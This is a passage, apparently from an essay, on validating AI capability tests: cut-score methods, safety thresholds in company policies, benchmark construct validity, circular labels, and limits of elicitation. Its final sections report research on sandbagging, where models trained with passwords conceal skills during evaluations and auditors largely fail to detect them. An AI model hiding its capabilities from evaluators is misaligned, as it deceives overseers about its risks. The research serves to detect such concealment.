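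3. Each expert's estimates are added up, and the average of the totals becomes the cut score.

If *p*ᵢⱼ is the estimate of expert *j* for question *i*, and there are *J* experts, the cut score is

(1 / *J*) × Σⱼ Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ

Suppose a test has four questions. One expert estimates 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 2.4. Two other experts' estimates add up to 2.0 and 2.8. The three totals average 2.4 out of 4, so the pass mark is 60%.

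The method becomes circular if the experts base their estimates on how existing candidates did. Exam boards sometimes show experts real results to keep their estimates realistic. If AI testers did the same, the experts might picture the best current model, call it borderline, and set the threshold close to its score. The experts also need to know what a borderline candidate is like. An experienced nurse has worked with many trainees who were only just ready to work alone, but nobody has seen many models that are only just able to help design a pathogen. Models can also fail easy questions and solve hard ones, so it is difficult to guess how a borderline model would do.

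OpenAI's survey of 14 experts, like the Angoff method, relies on expert judgement. However, OpenAI describes the survey as one influence on a single overall cutoff, whereas the Angoff method builds the cutoff from experts' estimates for each question. Question-by-question estimates would let outsiders see where the experts disagreed.

The *contrasting groups method* starts with candidates whose competence is already known. Supervisors might sort trainee nurses into those who are ready and those who aren't, without seeing their test scores. Everyone takes the test, and the exam board looks for the score that best separates the groups.

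For AI, testers could sort models by whether novices who used them succeeded at a harmless laboratory task. Suppose the four models that helped novices succeed scored 55, 62, 70 and 74 on a written test, and the four that didn't scored 30, 41, 48 and 58. A cut at 60 misses the useful model that scored 55. A cut at 50 catches all four useful models but also flags the one that scored 58 without helping. The better cut depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one, which the scores don't measure.

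The way models are sorted can make the threshold circular. If a company sorts models by its own earlier ratings, and it gave a High rating to every model above 31% on the same test, the method will return a cutoff of about 31%. That result would only reproduce the company's own rule, so it wouldn't be independent confirmation of the threshold. Sorting models by scores on a very similar test would cause much the same problem.

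The method also needs examples from both groups. No model is known to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology, so the second group has no examples. This is a practical reason to rely on expert estimates for the most extreme dangers, even though they are harder to check.

### Who should set the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the strict if-then rules in the company's first policy, from 2023. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. In February 2026, the company replaced this policy with a more flexible one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new version recommends that developers provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow all of its recommendations if its competitors don't.

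Anthropic says it needs flexibility partly because it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports the company's explanation that biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. A strict rule then has no definite result to apply to. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

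The argument about measurement is a good reason to let the tests change, but a weaker reason to let the promised response change, because a company can decide in advance what it will do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI did something like this with Astra when it applied stricter security before it was sure. The argument about competitors concerns what a company should do about a dangerous model, and doesn't justify vagueness about whether the model is dangerous.

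Critics doubt that companies can be trusted with so much discretion. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the policy's central principle is trust, because Anthropic can change the policy at any time and judges its own arguments. He calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with the decision to release that model but wrote that the process behind such decisions "is breaking down".

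A developer can also reword a threshold as models approach it. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new types of weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires a model that can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification that better matches the danger it has in mind, but a model that greatly helped such a team without replacing a specialist could plausibly have met the old wording and would not meet the new one. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and may soon face similar questions.

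Companies will sometimes need to revise a threshold because the first version was badly worded or aimed at the wrong danger. They can then judge the current model under both versions and publish both results. If the model is below both thresholds, the revision made no difference to it. If it is above the old threshold but below the new one, the company has to explain why that level of capability no longer needs the safeguards it once promised.

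Outsiders could also make the judgement. At OpenAI, an internal group advises on safeguards, but management makes the final decision. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Outside judges can make the same mistakes with baselines and cut scores, but they aren't waiting to release a model.

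## Checking a test against other tests and later outcomes

OpenAI's cut score of 31% on a virology test is useful only if answering those questions resembles helping a novice in a laboratory. Nobody can tell this from the questions alone, so testers have to compare the scores with something else.

Psychologists use three comparisons to validate a test. A test has *convergent validity* if its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same construct. It has *discriminant validity* if its scores agree less with scores on tests of different constructs. It has *predictive validity* if its scores forecast an outcome outside the test, such as how many novices complete a laboratory task.

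The idea of construct validity dates from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, who judged a test by whether its correlations with other measurements match those that a theory predicts. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, calls this view coherentist, meaning that researchers trust a test because it fits with many other measurements. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed checking the fit by measuring several constructs, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations.

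### Correlations that pass and correlations that fail

A correlation of 1 means that two tests agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In this invented example, a tester measures reasoning and knowledge, each with a multiple-choice test and a written test. The tester does this twice, with two different sets of tests:

| Tests compared | What they share | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
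| Reasoning (multiple choice) and reasoning (written) | Construct | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Knowledge (multiple choice) and knowledge (written) | Construct | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning and knowledge, both multiple choice | Format | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning and knowledge, both written | Format | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and knowledge (written) | Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning (written) and knowledge (multiple choice) | Neither | 0.35 | 0.35 |

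The first set passes because tests of the same construct agree strongly even in different formats, while the second fails because its scores depend mostly on how well a model handles the format. If the tester had used only multiple-choice tests, two reasoning tests might have correlated at 0.9, and nobody could have told whether the correlation came from reasoning ability or the shared format.

Noise can also make good tests fail. The *reliability* of a test is the correlation between its scores and those on an equivalent version of it. If two tests measure exactly the same thing and have reliabilities *a* and *b*, their expected correlation is only

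√(*a* × *b*)

Two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 can be expected to correlate at no more than 0.63, even if they measure the same thing. Reliability is low when all the models have similar scores, which is common at the top of old benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that the leading models were within 1 percentage point of each other on Math-500, which has 500 problems, while the standard error of a difference between two models was about 3.4 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* rated 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks as highly saturated. A weak correlation between two such benchmarks among the leading models is little evidence of whether they measure the same thing.

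### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran these checks on real benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They collected 17 capability tests and 39 safety tests, and gave 53 models up to 1,000 questions from each.

To find out which benchmarks should agree, they labelled each benchmark by what its own paper said it measured, grouping similar descriptions under one label. They used the categories from HELM, an earlier collection of benchmarks, where these existed. This gave four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety labels, such as bias and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests).

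They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four on which the answer format seemed to decide the scores. One of the latter, bAbI, required one-word replies, but the correct answer to 52 of its 1,000 questions was a two-step route such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on those questions.

For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they ranked the models on both and calculated the Spearman correlation. If *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, this is

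1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

when there are no ties. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

The capability benchmarks passed the convergent check. Pairs with the same capability label correlated consistently, and on average 0.29 more strongly than pairs with the same safety label. But the benchmarks failed the discriminant check. When summarisation is excluded, since it was distinct from the other capabilities, pairs with different capability labels correlated as strongly as pairs with the same label (a difference of 0.00).

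Desai and colleagues checked this with individual answers. They used a simpler version of the S-shaped curve in Kearns's thesis, in which a model's chance of answering correctly depends only on one ability and the question's difficulty. They fitted it to pairs of benchmarks, first with one ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark, and compared how well each version predicted held-back answers. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict better. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved prediction by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, and 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks. The reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were therefore no easier to tell apart than the two reasoning benchmarks.

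The method can detect a difference when there is one. Refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42 with over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model wrongly declines harmless requests. Using separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.062.

Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their label says. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as whether a man or a woman is strong, when the passage says only that both go to the gym, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. In one study, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ was the only bias benchmark in the study's sample that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

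### How far to trust the result

The result on reasoning and knowledge may partly reflect the choice of models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Kearns found that larger models tend to do better at almost everything, which makes scores on all tests correlate strongly. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the differences in scores on each test, the labelled skill for 5% and noise for 15%. Tests with the same label then correlate at 0.85 and tests with different labels at 0.80. Among models of similar size, general ability varies less, so the shares might be 20%, 20% and 60%. The correlations are then 0.40 and 0.20, and the same tests pass the discriminant check easily.

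Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, and suggest doing so in future work. They repeated the analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024, and eight of their nine main results held in both groups. But each group contained models of very different sizes.

We should also expect some correlation between reasoning and knowledge. In the leading theory of human abilities, as Freiesleben describes it, reasoning, memory and other abilities all correlate because of a general factor, but psychologists still treat them as distinct. With a theory of this kind, AI testers would know how large a correlation to expect, though Freiesleben accepts that reasoning in language models may be related to other capabilities differently.

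The testing conditions may have further blurred the distinction between reasoning and knowledge. Desai and colleagues limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens and told models to reply with only a letter or a word, so most models had no room to write out their working, even on law-school reasoning problems.

How a study labels its tests also affects the result. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but Desai and colleagues put it under "unsafe behaviour" along with a test of whether models flatter their users. WMDP tests knowledge, so a correlation with knowledge benchmarks would be unsurprising. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and the study counted those refusals as wrong answers, so the model's score depends on both its knowledge and how often it refuses.

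Desai and colleagues also conclude that benchmarks graded by a model resemble each other more than benchmarks with the same label do. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their analysis can hardly separate the effect of grading format from the effect of label. In the group they analysed, every benchmark graded by a model was a refusal test, and all but one of the refusal tests were graded by a model.

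The bias benchmarks provide better evidence because several of them measure both race and gender bias. The average correlation between race and gender scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between different benchmarks' scores for the same kind of bias. This pattern resembles the failing set in the invented table.

Other researchers can repeat these checks because Desai and colleagues published their data. A benchmark maker could run a new test on some of the same models and compare the rankings. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that all testers should publish each model's answer to each question, and offers a shared collection of 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

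### Comparing with tests that may be wrong

Showing convergent validity normally requires an older test that researchers already trust. Desai and colleagues point out that few, if any, AI benchmarks have been validated this way. If a new benchmark agrees with an older one, then, both may be good or both may have the same fault. Checking the older one against a third leaves the same doubt, because the third probably hasn't been validated either.

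They partly address this by comparing each benchmark with every other benchmark that has the same label. This helps if the benchmarks have different faults, but a majority can still be wrong. If four of five bias benchmarks mainly test reading, the fifth will look like the faulty one. BBQ's low correlation with other bias benchmarks is similarly hard to interpret, because those benchmarks often disagree with each other. A model can fail BBQ's questions through bad reasoning alone, which is stronger evidence against the benchmark and doesn't depend on any correlation.

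### How thermometers corrected people's senses

People who built the first thermometers had the same problem, since they had no trusted thermometer to check theirs against. The historian Hasok Chang calls their solution *epistemic iteration*. The HPS Podcast, introducing an interview with him, describes this as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct that position.

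The first standard for temperature was the human sense of warmth. It was good enough to show that early thermoscopes, which indicated warmer or colder without numbers, were roughly right. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives the same reading anywhere in the bowl. People had accepted the instrument because it mostly agreed with their senses, and could now use it to show where their senses were wrong.

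Lecture notes from NYU list two kinds of progress in Chang's account. One is *enrichment*, as when thermometers added numbers to what thermoscopes showed. The other is *self-correction*, as when people used thermoscopes to correct the sensations that thermoscopes were based on. Chang compares self-correction to looking through scratched glasses and seeing the scratches.

The history also shows a limit of rankings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, notes on Chang's book of that name, gives readings from thermometers filled with three liquids. All of them read 0 at one fixed point and 100 at the other:

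| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers rank these five temperatures identically, so their Spearman correlation is 1. But in the middle row, the mercury and alcohol thermometers read above 40 degrees and the water thermometer does not, so whether a rule for temperatures above 40 degrees applies would depend on which thermometer is used. Two AI tests could likewise rank 53 models in the same order and still put different models above a cut score of 50%. High rank correlations are evidence that a test orders models well, but they can't show that the cut score is in the right place.

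Scientists trusted their measurements more when instruments that worked in different ways agreed. In 1837, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which detects temperature through an electric current, and got −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that. The thermocouple also agreed with a thermometer based on the expansion of air. In the NYU notes, Chang calls this "quite an impressive consistent ring of measurement methods".

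### Progress or self-agreement

AI testing would be improving in Chang's sense if a new test exposed a fault in an old one and an independent check confirmed the fault. The audit of SWE-bench Verified came close to this, since engineers who read the problems found tests that rejected correct solutions. The best evidence of improvement would be a new test that also predicted results outside the laboratory better than the old one.

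A useful disagreement between tests should also lead to a testable explanation. Leading systems score above 90 on the document-reasoning section of *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark for business AI systems. Another benchmark, which uses companies' real document collections, gives leading systems far lower scores. *IBIB* accepts that the two can't be measuring the same construct and that the burden of explaining the difference falls on the benchmark with the higher scores. It suggests that its own documents are too easy, because they are synthetic, run to thirty pages rather than tens of thousands, and always contain the evidence needed. Its makers could test this by adding pages and removing the evidence from some documents. If scores then fell towards those on the other benchmark, they would know what their first version had missed.

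The same paper gives an example of self-agreement. It reports that four of the test's seven sections no longer separate the best systems, but calls this "a self-diagnosis of the instrument by the instrument", because the developers had already used the unseen questions that could have confirmed it. They also left the scoring unchanged, since reweighting it after seeing the results would have spoiled a comparison they had fixed in advance. Making the correction in the next version, with new questions held back, would preserve that comparison and allow the finding to be checked.

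Agreement means little if testers have selected for it. TimeSeriesExamAgent discarded question types on which a weaker model beat a stronger one, which pushes the results towards the expected ranking. Similarly, on a small scale, Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks that ranked three models differently from HELM, then reported that the remaining benchmarks correlated with HELM's results at 0.74 on average. They inspected the answers and found real format problems, which justified dropping the four, but the selection contributed to the 0.74.

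Another bad sign would be new tests agreeing more closely with each other without predicting outside results any better. Multiple-choice tests built from similar questions can share the same errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are accurate. A stronger set would combine different methods, such as multiple choice, written answers marked by experts, and practical tasks with a physical result.

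### Rankings that survive and scores that fall

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Paul argues that a score such as 95% combines two claims. The claim that a model ranks above others requires only a reliable test. The claim that it has a capability requires the result to hold beyond the benchmark. Paul predicts that rewording questions will preserve the rankings, but changing their structure will make scores collapse.

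Across 264,761 reworded questions, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was above 0.9, so fewer than one pair of models in twenty swapped order. On structurally new tests, scores fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro. Models still ranked in much the same order on the two SWE-bench tests.

The result on reworded questions is good evidence that rankings don't depend on exact wording. The ARC comparison is much weaker because the two scores appear to come from different systems and the newer test also measures efficiency. GPT-6 Astra's much higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that the low early scores didn't reflect a lasting limit of AI systems.

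The programming comparison supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The 16-point drop shows that a model scoring 93.9% on one test won't necessarily score 93.9% on another, but this could be because the second test is harder. If models rank in the same order on a structurally different test, the first test probably measured something beyond its own questions. Such agreement is a form of convergent validity, although both benchmarks had faulty problems.

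Paul also reports that, of two models with perfect scores, one was about 40 times as sensitive to rewording as the other. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) concludes, more optimistically, that very strong performance on a task indicates consistency on that task. Both findings can be right, because the ratio doesn't show how often either model changes its answer. If one model does so on 0.1% of rewordings and the other on 4%, the rates differ by a factor of 40, but both models are fairly consistent. If the rates are 2% and 80%, the second model's perfect score is misleading. Reports of the ratio should therefore include both rates.

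Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark may be a valid test of programming for one system but a poor test for one trained extensively on similar problems. Evidence that a benchmark is valid for 2024 models therefore doesn't necessarily apply to 2026 models.

How much this matters depends on how people use the score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* distinguishes benchmarks that guide a developer's own research from benchmarks that certify a system for others. A developer who misreads the first kind may waste a round of training. A safety threshold belongs to the second kind, and a wrong one can harm people who had no part in choosing the test. A reliable ranking may be enough for research, but a threshold needs evidence about what a model at that score can do.

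### Predicting results outside the test

Predictive validity is the most direct evidence of this sort. To check it, a tester records several models' scores, gives the models to people doing real work, and sees whether the higher-scoring models lead to better results.

Kwa and colleagues' comparison of contractors and maintainers on five real software issues, described earlier, was a small check of this kind. Models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, which is encouraging for using time horizons to predict success on work done by newcomers to a project. But five issues from one repository can't show that time horizons predict success in software work generally.

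The biology trial described earlier has a stronger design, because a random draw decided who could use AI models, and success meant completing laboratory tasks rather than answering questions about them. But it wasn't designed to validate a benchmark. Participants in the model group could use models from three developers, so the trial produced no separate success rate for each model to compare with its benchmark score. It therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI is right to assume that troubleshooting answers resemble help in a laboratory.

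A trial of this assumption would randomly assign one model to each group of novices and include models with a wide range of scores. The staff who judged success wouldn't know which model each novice had used. Otherwise, they might give novices with high-scoring models the benefit of the doubt, and the scores would then influence the outcome they were supposed to predict.

The number of models matters as well as the number of people. With a correlation of 0.6 between scores and success rates, the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.92 for eight models and from 0.39 to 0.75 for 50. Both intervals assume unrelated models, but several versions from one developer add less information than the same number of models from different developers. A trial with 50 groups of novices, one for each model, would be very expensive, so testers may have to pool results from several smaller trials.

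Records from ordinary use would be cheaper, but companies mostly deploy models that have already done well on tests. If the correlation among all models is *r*, and the deployed models' scores vary only *u* times as much as those of the full set, the correlation among deployed models is roughly

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

With *r* at 0.7 and *u* at 0.4, this is about 0.37. A company that looked only at the models it deployed could conclude that a useful test had little value.

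Enforcing a cut score for dangerous capabilities can remove the evidence needed to check it. If a company restricts every model that scores above 31%, nobody finds out what novices would have done with unrestricted access to those models. A year without attacks could mean that the safeguards worked or that the models were never dangerous enough to need them. Testers can measure success at harmless tasks that require the same laboratory skills, but then they need evidence that those tasks resemble the dangerous ones.

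## Checking a test on cases where the answer is known

Testers can also try a test on cases whose answers they already know, as a laboratory tries a new blood test on samples from people with and without a disease. This works only if the known answers come from a source other than the thing being checked. Software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an example of what goes wrong when they don't.

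### Sepsis labels computed from the inputs

Hospital databases don't usually record exactly when a patient developed sepsis, so researchers training prediction software computed the answers, called labels, by applying an official definition to each patient's readings. On one such scale, for example, a patient has reached the mildest stage if at least two of four readings are abnormal, such as a heart rate above 90 or a temperature above 38°C. The researchers then gave the software those same readings as inputs.

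When labels are computed from a definition, software trained on them can predict them almost perfectly by learning that definition. Its accuracy then shows only that it has recovered a definition the researchers already had. *False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) cites a review of 22 studies of sepsis prediction, 21 of which computed their labels from official definitions.

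Schamoni and colleagues at Heidelberg University fixed this problem by asking doctors. For about a year, senior doctors in a Mannheim intensive care unit filled in a daily questionnaire about each patient. They were told to use their own judgement rather than follow the guidelines strictly. This produced labels for 620 patients, 200 of whom developed sepsis.

Pairs of doctors independently rated 127 patients, and their agreement on whether a patient had sepsis was 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Agreement between the doctors' judgements and labels computed from Sepsis-3, the current official definition, was only 0.34 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale, and nearly the same on Krippendorff's alpha.

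The low figure doesn't prove that the doctors were right. Only three took part, all from one unit, and they may have shared habits. But no formula turned the readings into their judgements, so software could fail to predict them. The new software did about as well as earlier systems had done on computed labels, and its predictions could also contradict the definition. A rising level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, counts towards sepsis under Sepsis-3, but the new software treated it as a sign of lower risk. That may be a medical discovery or an accident of a small sample. Software trained to reproduce the definition would have been unlikely to show this pattern.

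### A test for circular labels

People who download a data set may not know how its makers produced the labels. Hagmann and Riezler designed a statistical test to find out. It uses *generalized additive models*, which have one curve for each feature (a column of the input data) and predict a label by adding up the values of those curves. For example, a patient's predicted risk might be the sum of values from a heart rate curve, a temperature curve, and curves for other features.

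The test has four steps:

1. Fit a generalized additive model to every subset of the features, or of those under suspicion.
2. Calculate how much of the variation in the labels each model explains.
3. Find the simplest model that explains nearly all of it.
4. Add the remaining features and check whether their curves are flat at zero.

The measure in the second step is *explained deviance*. It compares a model's error with the error from predicting the average label every time. For ordinary numerical labels it is

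*D*² = 1 − Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

where *y*ᵢ is a label, *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's prediction and *ȳ* is the average label. If four labels are 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the model predicts 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the two sums are 0.16 and 1, so *D*² is 0.84.

The fourth step separates features that define the label from features that only predict it well. Other features can normally explain some of the variation in the label that a good predictor misses, but a defining feature leaves no variation to explain.

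Hagmann and Riezler tried the test on data for patent search, where software looks for earlier patents relevant to a new application. The makers of the data had graded relevance from 0 to 3 according to who cited the earlier patent and whether it covered the same invention. The data also had three columns recording these facts and two measuring how similar the texts were. The citation columns alone explained 100% of the variation, and the text measures alone explained 62%. With all five columns in the model, the curves for the text measures were flat.

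They also trained a neural network to sort patents into relevant and irrelevant. It scored 100% on F1, a measure that combines the share of relevant patents a search finds with the share of its results that are relevant. When they set the citation columns to zero, F1 fell to 0%. A network trained without those columns scored 75.9%. The circular network looked much better in testing but would fail on an application whose citations nobody had listed yet, which is when people need a search.

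### Labels made by a filter model

The same test could expose adversarial filtering. In an invented example, a data set has 1,000 questions, each labelled "hard" or "easy". Its columns give each question's length, subject and number of reasoning steps, and whether model A answered it correctly. The researcher doesn't know that "hard" means "failed by model A".

| Columns in the model | Explained deviance | Curves |
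|---|---|---|
| Length, subject and steps | 30% | All three contribute |
| Model A's result | 100% | Reproduces the label exactly |
| All four | 100% | Length, subject and steps are flat |

Here "hard" just means that model A failed the question, so the researcher would learn nothing from finding that model A does badly on hard questions.

The test can miss weaker forms of the same problem. Suppose the column records model A's answers from a second run, and the two runs have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example of 1,000 questions. The column then explains 0.8², or 64%, of the deviance. If it instead held another model's answers, with a correlation of 0.52, it would explain 27%. The labels depend on model A's failures in both cases, but neither figure is close to 100%. Hagmann and Riezler call this dependence partial circularity. When they gave a network only one of the three citation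 columns, it scored 83%, and the text measures still contributed to its predictions.

The test can't find a defining feature that isn't in the data. If the makers had deleted the column for model A, the best remaining model would have explained 30% of the variation and the labels would have looked sound. Hagmann and Riezler therefore ask the makers of data sets to publish any rule they used to produce labels, which is more reliable than trying to detect the rule afterwards.

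Adding up a separate curve for each feature can also miss rules that depend on a combination of features. Suppose a tester labels a question "informative" if exactly one of two models solves it. If each model solves half the questions, and whether one solves a question is unrelated to whether the other does, the two separate curves explain 0% of the variation in the labels, even though the two results together determine the label. A version of the test with a joint curve for each pair of features would catch this rule, but not every rule involving three models.

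Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, found another gap when they ran the test on Sepsis-3 labels. The definition requires a suspected infection and an organ-failure score of at least 2, but the test flagged only the infection. Of 28,122 observations with an infection, only 522 had a score below 2, so in that hospital's data the infection alone nearly determined the label. Data from patients with milder infections might have revealed the score's role.

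### Known groups that are too far apart

A lack of borderline cases can also mislead people who validate tests of capability. In *known-groups validation*, a tester compares the scores of two groups that are known to differ, to check whether the test can distinguish them at all. Exam boards use a similar comparison to choose a pass mark. Both uses require independent evidence about who belongs in each group.

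Nearly any test will separate a small, old model from the strongest one available, so doing so is weak evidence that the test will correctly classify models close to the threshold. In medicine, *spectrum bias* occurs when researchers try a test on severely ill patients and healthy volunteers, which makes it look more accurate than it is when doctors use it on people with mild or ambiguous symptoms.

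Two figures describe a test's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of models above the threshold that the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of models below it that the test clears. Suppose that one model in five is above the threshold, and that both figures are 98% for groups that are far apart but 70% for models near the threshold. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | 98% sensitivity and specificity | 70% sensitivity and specificity |
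|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold and flagged | 196 | 140 |
| Above the threshold and missed | 4 | 60 |
| Below the threshold and flagged | 16 | 240 |
| Below the threshold and cleared | 784 | 560 |
| Share of flagged models that are above the threshold | 92% | 37% |

With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share *p* of models above the threshold, the bottom row is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

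A developer who validated the test on the easy groups would expect 92% of positive results to be right, but near the threshold most would be wrong. The test would also miss 60 dangerous models instead of 4.

A positive result is right 37% of the time if one in five of the models near the threshold is above it. If half of them were above it, a positive result would be right 70% of the time, but a negative result would be wrong 30% of the time. A tester therefore needs known cases near the threshold and an estimate of what share of the models there are above it.

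### Why a failed test doesn't show a missing capability

The hardest known cases to find are models that *lack* a dangerous capability, since a model that fails might succeed with better elicitation. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that it may be impossible to tell a latent capability from an absent one by comparing demonstrated behaviour alone.

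*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *exhibiting* a capability from *possessing* it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it give such answers. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. One reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that a model possesses a skill, but showing that it doesn't would require ruling out every reasonable prompt.

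A report of a negative result should therefore describe the elicitation used. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without this information is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR in which changing the elicitation affected performance on certain multi-step tasks much more than changing the model version did.

Describing the elicitation doesn't show that it was sufficient, and testers may be tempted to stop when the score looks about right. Suppose a model can score 80% with the best prompt. One team expects 50%, gets 52% with its third prompt and stops. Another expects 75%, so it keeps going after getting 52% and reaches 76% with its twelfth prompt. Each team finds roughly what it expected because it stops when the score is close to its forecast. If the first team then cites its 52% as evidence for its forecast, the argument is circular.

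Testers could fix the amount of effort in advance, or stop after a set number of attempts in a row bring no improvement. Either rule removes the circularity, but a score can also stop rising because the tester has run out of good ideas.

The pattern of wrong answers can sometimes reveal a hidden skill. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies an idea that neuropsychologists use to check whether patients' symptoms are genuine. A person who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and will get 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. Someone who scores far below chance probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. However, when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A score near chance is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the answers.

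A score below chance can mislead too. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below chance on Ovcharov's questions because of the filter, and nothing suggests that it was deliberately underperforming.

### Models with a known hidden skill

To find out how much elicitation misses, researchers need models with a hidden skill of known size. Greenblatt and colleagues made some in 2024 by training language models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password. They measured the skill by supplying the password, then tried to recover it without the password through further training, known as fine-tuning. The results differed by task and by the quality of the examples used:

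- For programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance.
- For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it took a few hundred examples.
- For explaining errors in computer code, performance stayed well below the level reached with the password, even with good demonstrations.
- With demonstrations from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the password level, however many there were.

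The last result matters most for very capable models, because testers may be unable to write good demonstrations if the model's hidden skill exceeds their own. Greenblatt and colleagues say this result weakens the conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

Testers who can't write a good answer may still recognise one, so Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding the models for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming but worked much less well in mathematics, where the models' visible performance was so poor that they produced few correct answers to reward.

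These were small models by today's standards, and the researchers knew that each one had a hidden skill, whereas someone testing a new model doesn't know whether it has one.

### Testers who didn't know which models were hiding a skill

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sandbagging, which means concealing a capability during an evaluation, could be detected. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test unless given a password, and three were benign. A blue team had to work out which were which.

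The teams first played a practice game in which the red team made little effort to deceive. The blue team mostly succeeded by reading the models' answers and varying the prompts, though it missed one of the two sandbagging models. In the real game, the red team tried to win. The blue team had 160 person-hours and could also examine the models' internal activity, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged all three benign ones to be sandbagging, partly because the red team had trained odd but harmless behaviors into them.

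This is how spectrum bias might look in an AI evaluation. Anyone who had validated the blue team's methods only on the practice models would have expected a much better result. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models per game are too few to estimate an error rate.

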